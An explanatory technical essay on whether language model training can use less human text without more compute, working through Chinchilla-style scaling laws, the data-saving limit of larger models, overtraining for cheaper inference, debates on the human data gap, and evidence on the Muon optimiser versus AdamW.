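# The trade-off between sample efficiency and compute efficiency in language model training

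## What sample efficiency and compute efficiency measure

Sample efficiency measures how little human-written text a training method needs to bring a language model, a program that learns to predict text, to a given level of performance. Many papers call this data efficiency. Compute efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations the method needs to reach that level. Some advances in training have reduced both the text and the arithmetic required. Others reduce the text only by using more arithmetic, and researchers disagree about whether future methods will have to do the same.

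### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token in English is about 0.8 of a word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

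Loss measures a model's average error on text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven. Researchers mostly use a fixed loss to represent "a given level of performance". *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this, since it found that models with lower loss also did better on standard question-answering tests, though the models were small.

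Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. If T is the number of tokens the model processes, then

C ≈ 6 × N × T.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) credits this shortcut to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and checks it against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two figures agree to within about 10%. The 2022 paper's best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4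 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

C includes the compute used for training but not the compute used to run the finished model for its users. It should also include any compute used to make extra training text, though papers do not always count it.

### Unique tokens and processed tokens

The T in that formula counts every token the model processes, including text it has read before. U is the amount of distinct real text. T and U are equal in single-pass training, where the model reads each real token once and nothing else. Making several passes over the text (each full pass is an epoch) or adding synthetic text raises T without changing U. The extra tokens a developer gets by repeating or rewriting real text are called derived tokens.

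Chinchilla's training repeated some data, although most people treat it as a single-pass model. It made 3.4 passes over the Wikipedia text and 1.24 over the main web collection. Based on the proportions Hoffmann and colleagues list, roughly 1.27 trillion of the 1.4 trillion tokens processed were unique. The gap between processed and unique tokens can be far wider. A 300-million-parameter model trained by Kim and colleagues did best with 16 passes over 200 million tokens, for a total of 3.2 billion processed tokens.

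Papers use "data efficiency" for savings in either unique tokens or processed tokens, which causes confusion. Kim and colleagues report a recipe that needs 5.17 times less data, by which they mean unique tokens, with no limit on how often the model trains on them. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) uses the phrase for processed tokens. It compares two optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters) and defines their relative data efficiency as the ratio of the tokens each needs to reach the same loss. A survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), uses the phrase in a third sense, to mean selecting the examples that teach the model most per token.

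The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), describes sample efficiency as how much data a learner needs to see in a domain to become competent in it. This definition leaves unclear whether a model that reads one book sixteen times has seen one book's worth of data or sixteen. Statistics on the size of training sets usually count only unique data, as Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) does. Whether human text will run short depends on the number of unique tokens used, U, so "sample efficiency" below always means reaching the same loss with fewer unique tokens.

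### The single-pass scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β.

The original law uses D instead of U because it assumes one pass over the data, which makes the numbers of unique and processed tokens equal. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

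E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the additional loss of the best possible model with N parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. B/U^β is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

That last term combines the effects of having too little information in the text and taking too few training steps to learn from it. In single-pass training, more text always means more steps, so single-pass experiments cannot separate the two effects. Methods that repeat or rewrite text add steps without adding source text, and their value depends on how much of the term is due to too few steps.

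The law explains why Chinchilla did well. Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, and Chinchilla 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Compute-optimal training means splitting a fixed compute budget between model size and tokens to get the lowest loss. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher had only about one, so it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Many developers now deliberately go far past 20, because a small model trained on a lot of text takes little compute to run.

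The form of the law has held up better than its constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data and found that the published values fit it poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits well when researchers use all the original data, but predicts poorly when they fit it to small runs and extrapolate to runs with 50 times the compute. The constants also vary with the text and the training setup. For example, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated β at about 0.44. Calculations that depend on the exact exponents may therefore be unreliable, especially far outside the range of the experiments.

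### Frontiers at a fixed loss

Every training recipe that reaches a given target loss uses some amount of unique text (U) and compute (C), so it can be plotted as a point with U on one axis and C on the other. For example, recipe P might need 100 billion tokens and 10 units of compute, Q 50 billion tokens and 20 units, and R 60 billion tokens and 30 units. Q is better than R because it uses less of both. The choice between P and Q depends on whether text or compute is scarcer. P and Q lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where using less of one resource requires using more of the other.

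Going from P to Q is a move along the frontier, and it can happen within a single method. Under the single-pass law, for instance, a developer can make the model larger, which shrinks the A/N^α term and allows a larger B/U^β term, so training needs less text. The compute-optimal recipe is the point on that curve with the least compute, so training on less text than that takes more compute.

Now suppose someone invents an optimiser that reaches the same loss with 45 billion tokens and 9 units of compute, less of both than P, Q or R. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that reduces the amount needed of one resource without increasing the amount needed of the other. It also moves the known frontier outward. The known frontier is the set of best combinations of tokens and compute that the training methods found so far can achieve.

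The frontier of all possible methods lies beyond the frontier of known methods, and nobody knows where. A trade-off measured between today's methods might therefore reflect a deep limit on learning, or it might disappear with a better algorithm. Claims of Pareto improvement are also relative to a baseline. A new method that beats R on both measures has improved on R, but unless it also beats P or Q, it has not improved on what was already possible. This is a concern when a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with a baseline left at its default settings.

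### Why the two costs often fall together

In single-pass training, T equals U, so C ≈ 6 × N × U. If the model size is fixed, each token takes about 6N operations to process, so a method that needs half as many tokens also needs half the compute.

In the Muon experiments, for example, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens to reach a loss of 3.2 with AdamW, a standard optimiser, than with Muon. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Muon therefore saved about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, minus the extra arithmetic its updates require. If no tokens were repeated, it also reduced the distinct text needed by about 2 billion tokens.

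The link depends on three conditions, which a slightly fuller account of the cost makes visible:

C = c × T + G,

where c is the cost of processing one token and G is the compute spent on producing synthetic text. Ordinary single-pass training has c ≈ 6N, T = U and G = 0.

Repetition makes T larger than U. Sixteen passes over the same text take sixteen times as much compute as one. Synthetic text also raises T, and it makes G positive, sometimes by a large amount. Qin and colleagues used a model of 1.7 billion parameters to paraphrase their corpus, but left generation out of their training compute, reasoning that it can run separately from training. Generating a token takes at least one forward pass, or about 2 × 1.7 billion = 3.4 billion operations. Training their largest model, which has 600 million parameters, on that token takes about 3.6 billion. Counting generation would therefore roughly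 double the compute for each new paraphrased token. For their smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, it would multiply the compute by about forty. A developer who trains many models on the same paraphrases can spread the generation compute across them. Some methods also raise c by doing more work at each training step.

Qin and colleagues also supply a convenient way to describe what derived tokens are worth. They replace U in the scaling law with

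U + η × D′,

where D′ is the number of derived tokens and η, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. The sum is the number of effective tokens: how many fresh real tokens would have produced the same loss. With no derived tokens the formula reduces to the single-pass law.

Suppose a model reaches its target with 20 billion fresh tokens, and a developer wants the same model to get there with 5 billion fresh tokens plus repeats. The repeats must be worth 15 billion fresh tokens. Since a repeated token is worth at most one fresh token, the developer needs at least 15 billion repeats, and the model processes at least 20 billion tokens in total. Plain repetition, at a fixed model size and fixed compute per token, can therefore reduce the text needed but not the compute. To reduce both, a method has to make the model learn more from each processed token.

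### Compute per real token and total compute

Dividing total compute by unique tokens gives the compute per real token, C/U. In ordinary single-pass training it is just 6N. People often describe data-saving methods as ones that "do more computation per example", and the phrase makes them sound expensive. Whether they are depends on how much data they save, because

total compute = compute per real token × unique tokens.

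If the data needed falls k-fold and compute per real token rises m-fold, total compute is multiplied by m/k, so training uses less data and less compute when m is smaller than k.

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is close to compute-optimal by one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates. Two hypothetical new methods reach the same loss with a quarter of the text, but one triples the compute per real token and the other multiplies it by eight.

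| Method | Unique tokens | Operations per real token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass baseline | 20 billion | 6 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| A quarter of the text, 3 times the compute per real token | 5 billion | 18 billion | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
| A quarter of the text, 8 times the compute per real token | 5 billion | 48 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

The method that triples compute per real token cuts total compute by 25%, so it improves both sample efficiency and compute efficiency. The method that multiplies compute per real token by eight doubles total compute. It uses less text but more compute, which may still be worthwhile if text is scarce. Total compute stays the same if compute per real token rises fourfold.

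A rise in C/U is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the ratio rises whenever data use falls by a larger factor than compute, even if compute also falls a great deal.

### The claim that sample efficiency will cost compute

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Samuel Knoche, discusses the apparent gap between how much data people and language models need to learn. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. According to Knoche, some people infer from this gap that far better learning algorithms remain undiscovered. One example is the researcher Steven Byrnes, who has guessed that a human-level AI could learn everything it needs on a single gaming graphics card. Knoche thinks the gap is mostly an artefact of unfair comparisons, and that the ways of closing the rest mostly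 require more compute.

In section 3c of the post, Knoche grants that some algorithmic methods improve both sample and compute efficiency over simply adding more unique text. The example is a warm-up phase in which the model trains on neural cellular automata, a kind of simulated grid pattern, before it trains on any language. But as researchers use up such easy improvements and approach the Pareto frontier, Knoche expects that "sample-efficiency gains will increasingly need to be paid for with compute". The example here is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model trained on a body of text generates new documents to add to it.

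The trade-off is partly a matter of definition. On a Pareto frontier, using less text or less compute means using more of the other, so if the field ever reached the frontier of all possible methods, any further saving of text would require more compute. Evidence is needed to tell how close the field is to that frontier and how much compute each further saving would take. The cellular automata result does not help much with either question, since it shows only that improvement was still possible at the time.

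Knoche also shifts between two claims about compute. Section 3c ends by saying that most of the remaining gains come from "spending more compute per real example". Elsewhere Knoche makes the stronger prediction that closing the gap will take more total compute than today's leading systems use. The first claim could be true even if total compute for a given loss keeps falling, as in the table's middle row. Only a rise in total compute would support Knoche's conclusion that algorithmic progress is unlikely to bring training within reach of consumer hardware.

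A commenter on the post raised a different objection. The commenter wrote that tricks such as rereading the same text help engineers who have plenty of compute and little data, but are largely irrelevant to comparing machines with people, who cannot replay an experience without missing new ones. On this view, processed tokens matter as well as unique ones, so a method that lowers U by raising T does not make the machine a better learner in the sense that interests Byrnes.

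### Why the question matters now

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of human text. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year, and Kim and colleagues use 3%.

In compute-optimal training, model size and text grow in roughly equal proportion, so a fivefold rise in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five). Training sets grew at close to that rate for years, about 2.4-fold annually according to the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper. This cannot continue for long, because the stock of text grows by at most a tenth each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, and projected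 that training sets would reach the size of the usable stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Once a developer is using all the available text, a year of fivefold growth in compute raises the compute available per real token at least 4.5-fold.

How much developers can gain from using synthetic text is still uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining (the main phase of training on general text), although mixtures of real and synthetic text have sped up training by five to ten times in some experiments.

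## Saving data by making the model larger

The most direct way to train on less text is to use a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues found this in 2020 with models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The larger models reached a given loss in fewer steps and with fewer tokens. The researchers concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. By their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

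Hoffmann and colleagues rejected the earlier advice to grow models faster than their training text, but kept the observation that larger models need less text to reach a given loss. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and they traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through long runs were higher than those of runs planned to end at that point. By then several developers had trained very large models on modest amounts of text. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

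### The most that size can save

The single-pass law from the previous section, L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β, gives a limit on what size can do. Call A/N^α the size term and B/U^β the data term. In single-pass training compute is about 6 × N × U, so a developer on a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must use about 1% less text. The larger model removes about α% of the size term, and the lost text adds about β% to the data term. Loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

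αA/N^α = βB/U^β.

At this compute-optimal point the size term is β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can therefore let its data term grow by a factor of 1 + β/α and still reach the same loss. Since the data term falls as U^β rises, the text can shrink by at most a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. The corrected exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling* (0.3478 and 0.3658) give about 7.1. Qin and colleagues' exponents (0.283 and 0.435) also give about 8.5, and their confidence intervals allow values from about 6 to 13. They used different text and models of only 14 to 600 million parameters.

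### The price of each saving

Stopping short of infinity has a finite price. If the developer divides the text by k and wants the same loss, the model must grow by

N′/N = [1 + (α/β)(1 − k^β)]^(−1/α),

and compute changes by (N′/N)/k, because each token costs more to process but there are fewer of them. The table uses the *Chinchilla Scaling* exponents and starts from 20 tokens per parameter.

| Text used | Model size | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
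|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1× | 1× | 20 |
| Two thirds | 1.6× | 1.07× | 8 |
| Half | 2.5× | 1.26× | 4 |
| A third | 6.2× | 2.1× | 1 |
| A quarter | 17× | 4.3× | 0.3 |
| A fifth | 62× | 12× | 0.06 |
| A sixth | about 450× | about 75× | 0.007 |

Compute rises slowly at first as a developer moves from the compute-optimal point to a larger model and less text. Using 10% less text takes only about 0.4% more compute, and using half as much takes about 25% more. The other two sets of exponents give the same results to within a few percent.

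After that, the required model size rises steeply. Each cut in text enlarges the data term, so the size term must shrink by the same amount to keep their sum constant, and each halving of the size term requires a model 7.3 times larger. With a sixth of the text, the size term must fall to 12% of its original value. With a seventh, it must fall to about 1%, which requires a model about 240,000 times larger. If the text is cut by more than a factor of 7.1, the data term alone exceeds the allowed total, and no model is large enough.

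Gopher is an unintended example of this trade-off. It has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the *Chinchilla Scaling* constants, it should match the loss of a compute-optimal model with about 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens. Compared with that model, Gopher used a third of the text, six times the parameters and twice the compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

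The lower rows of the table are outside the range of the experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* left five runs out of its main fit because the law described them badly, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute, and the paper doesn't explain why. Training on a quarter of the text already means only 0.3 tokens per parameter, so it may actually need well over 4.3 times the compute.

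A scaling law that adds a size term to a data term assumes that extra parameters help equally however much text the model sees. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this assumption on their own grid of training runs (SK-Grid) and a previously published one (Farseer), and found that extra parameters help less when training text is scarce. Their alternative law raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power of about 0.3 to 0.45. On the largest held-out SK-Grid runs, it cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%.

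Holding the loss fixed still fixes the sum inside the brackets, so the same formula gives the limit. On SK-Grid the limit drops to 2.7, and halving the text doubles the compute. The change is smaller on Farseer. On the original Chinchilla runs the fitted power was much closer to 1, so the simple sum is roughly right there.

Other data imply a higher limit. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models and fitted the ordinary law to different subsets of them. The fitted exponents are much smaller, and the limit is very sensitive to β. When α and β are equal, the limit is 2^(1/β), so halving β squares it.

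| Fit | α | β | Largest possible data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5× |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, ordinary law | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1× |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, their law | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7× |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, ordinary law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14× |
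| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, their law | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7× |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 34× |
| Sardana and colleagues, runs up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | about 1,700× |

The figure of 1,700 deserves little weight because it comes from a fit that puts E, the loss that no model can remove, at 0.17, compared with 1.45 for the fit to all the runs. An E that low implies that text is almost perfectly predictable, which leaves a great deal of loss for an infinitely large model to remove.

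Scaling laws that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions far beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a target loss. Those predictions kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, and predicting the performance of an infinitely large model on a fixed amount of text requires extrapolating even further.

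I would trust the top half of the table as a rough guide and read the limit as "somewhere around three to fifteen, probably".

The limit also applies only to single-pass training. The data term covers the effect of too few training steps as well as too little text, so more training on the same text could in principle get past the limit.

### Small models on extra text

Most commercial pressure runs the other way. Running a finished model takes about 2N operations per token, so a developer with many users wants N to be small. Sardana and colleagues added this cost to the problem and looked for the model that minimises

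6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

at a fixed loss. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. The cheapest choice is then a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%. They also checked that small models go on learning for that long. A 150-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than fits to ordinary runs predict.

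Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. The constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* imply that a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and need only 650 billion tokens. Meta used about 23 times as much text and 5.5 times as much training compute to get a model a quarter of the size. The smaller model uses about 50 billion fewer operations for each token it processes, so the savings offset the extra training compute after roughly 11 trillion tokens of use. These estimates are rough because Meta used different text and trained far beyond the fitted range.

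The incentive to train smaller models on more text is stronger now that developers often sample many answers to a question and keep a good one, because a small model can produce more samples for the same money. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added repeated sampling to the scaling law, using 106 models of up to 901 million parameters. For a fixed budget per answer, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. They tested only simple tasks, because models of that size cannot do hard ones.

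The amount of text developers use is therefore a poor guide to the least they could use. For Llama 3's small model, a business decision accounted for a factor of about 23 in the amount of text.

### Brain size and the human learner

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel uses the infinite-model limit to argue that brain size cannot explain why humans need so much less data than language models. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel puts at close to a million times as many. Some people attribute this gap to the size of the brain, since larger models need less data. Patel calculates that with the Chinchilla constants, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only by a factor of about ten, and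 concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The figure of 200 million is reasonable because it corresponds to about 12 hours a day for 18 years. The million-fold gap is a high estimate. Knoche's LessWrong post lists open models trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's exposure.

Patel's factor of ten is close to the 7 to 8.5 calculated above. Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The limit ranges from 2.7 to 1,700 in the table of fits, but even 1,700 is far below 75,000, so the conclusion holds.

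The conclusion also holds for an overtrained small model, although enlarging one can save more data than Patel's factor, which applies to a compute-optimal model. By the *Chinchilla Scaling* constants, an infinitely large model could match Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version with about 90 billion tokens, which is roughly 1/170 of the data that version was trained on but still 450 times what a person gets.

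Knoche's appeal to brain size is therefore weaker than it looks. Knoche compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times larger. Patel's figures, 100 trillion and 5 trillion, make it 20 times larger. In either case, by the formula relating model size to data, the larger model would need about a quarter as much text. Knoche warns that a synapse may be worth more or less than a parameter, but this hardly matters, because even an infinitely large model would cut the text needed only by a factor of seven.

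Model size may explain more in Knoche's other example, self-driving cars. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters at low precision, and the company compensates for this limit with billions of miles of driving data. This resembles the overtrained small model, where adding parameters saves the most data. The exponents were fitted to text, however, and may not hold for driving.

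Patel's argument has a gap, because the scaling law predicts how much text one model needs to match another model's loss, and people do not reach that loss. Knoche notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022. Yet a person with 200 million tokens of experience is better than the models at many things the law does not measure. The law shows that a larger model could not reach today's losses with only as much text as a human gets, but it cannot be used to estimate how much text a model would need to learn a new job as quickly as a person does.

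### Prior knowledge and the senses

Knoche puts more weight on what learners already know. In a 2018 experiment that the post describes, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise ladders, keys or monsters. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but over twenty to finish the disguised version, so much of their apparent speed at learning the original came from prior knowledge.

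Language models show the same effect. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on whole games but never scored them on how to reply to a check. When they restored that part of the training, the models learned to reply legally with under 1% of the tokens that a fresh model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short restart phase. When they scrambled the rule so that it was equally complex but no longer made sense as chess, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens, so the saving depended partly on relevant knowledge. The saving also grew as the models improved.

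This supports Knoche's point that we can't say how much data a skill takes until we know what the learner started with. The models still need far more data than people do. One of them needed about a million tokens of chess to shift a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, while a person can learn the rule from a sentence.

It also doesn't explain where human prior knowledge comes from. Patel argues that evolution cannot have supplied it ready-made, because the genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome actually holds about 0.75 gigabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each), which strengthens the argument. Patel thinks evolution found good learning settings and goals, and that the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime. Patel also points out that models need a great deal of expert data for each new skill, even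 after pretraining has given them prior knowledge.

If people acquire most of their knowledge after birth, the senses are the obvious source. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. At four bits per token, that is 600 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as in a 40-trillion-token training set. Patel counts the same kind of experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than in a training set. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert a stream of highly repetitive images into tokens. Whether people learn from less data than models depends on which conversion is used.

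Citing a figure from memory, Byrnes objected in the comments that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, yet people born blind are about as capable as everyone else. Patel makes a similar point. This is good evidence that the volume of visual data is not what makes people intelligent. But it does not support a 75,000-fold gap, because removing 99% of Knoche's visual estimate still leaves about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of the training set. For the gap to be larger, people would have to learn very little per bit from hearing and touch. That may be true, but the blindness example does not show it.

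Byrnes's better objection is that no existing general learning algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons, even after training on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds. This objection doesn't depend on counting data, and Byrnes argues that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives 60% odds that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system, perhaps with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Knoche also expects the missing ideas to need more compute in some form, but allows that this may be a failure to imagine the alternatives.

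## Optimisers, data filters and warm-up data that aim to cut both costs

A model larger than the compute-optimal size needs less text to reach the same performance, but more compute to train. Better optimisers, filters that remove poor text, and a short warm-up on synthetic data before training on language may reduce both. Knoche grants that such gains exist but expects them to run out, so it matters how large they are and whether other researchers can reproduce them.

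### How Muon differs from AdamW

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training software computes a gradient for every parameter, a number showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. AdamW, the default optimiser for nearly a decade, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

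v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter w by the rule

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Dividing by √v makes a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients.

AdamW handles each parameter separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ignores correlations between the rows and columns of the matrix that a layer's parameters form. Muon works on the whole matrix at once. It keeps only the running average of the gradient, arranged as a matrix M. This matrix factors into M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. A few strong directions tend to dominate. Muon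 sets all the singular values to roughly 1, so the update is close to UVᵀ and changes the layer about equally in every direction.

Finding the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then five times over replaces M with

aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M.

Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. The table shows how two singular values change with the commonly used coefficients a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

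| Direction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| Weaker | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The two directions start tenfold apart and end up equal. These coefficients raise small values quickly but leave them spread around 1 rather than exactly at 1. Five rounds may not be enough for much weaker directions, which is why *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks how singular values change during training in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

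Muon updates only the matrices in the network's hidden layers. AdamW still updates the output layer and the embedding table, which holds the list of numbers representing each token.

The extra arithmetic is small if batches are large. For an n × n matrix, each round takes three matrix multiplications of about 2n³ operations each, so five rounds take about 30n³ operations. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B. The overhead is therefore about 5n/B, or 1% for n = 4,096 and a batch of 2 million tokens.

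### How much Muon saves

The best-known estimate is that Muon halves the compute needed for training. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported a twofold speed-up over AdamW for models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper *Muon* (2025) found that Muon reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of the operations AdamW needed. In single-pass training, this would greatly improve both sample efficiency and compute efficiency. Several developers have adopted Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

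Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that much of the claimed saving comes from comparing new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate gave AdamW a twofold speed-up in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model. They then tuned eleven optimisers separately on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens as any of the others, so switching optimiser saved at most about 29% of the tokens.

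The advantage also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speed-up was only about 1.1 times, which saves 9% of the tokens. It brought no gain on standard tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0% after 193 billion tokens. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW.

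Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinking speed-up to poorly chosen hyperparameters. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model gets wider, and a full search on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers extrapolate from small ones. Qiu and colleagues worked out how these settings should change for each optimiser. With their rules, Muon kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules the speed-up soon vanished.

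Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute. By the same arithmetic, a 1.4-fold speed-up and a 1.1-fold speed-up differ by only about 1.2% in loss. There is some reason to side with Qiu and colleagues, because Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings to the 1.2-billion-parameter models, and the check they describe against a full search at that size was for AdamW, not Muon.

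Results from Khona and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia also count against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters. They trained a standard 8-billion-parameter model and larger ones with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW with training sets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Part of the advantage comes from how the optimisers handle very large batches, which developers use to spread the work over many chips. AdamW got worse at the largest batch sizes, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. A speed-up measured with small batches may therefore understate what a large developer gains.

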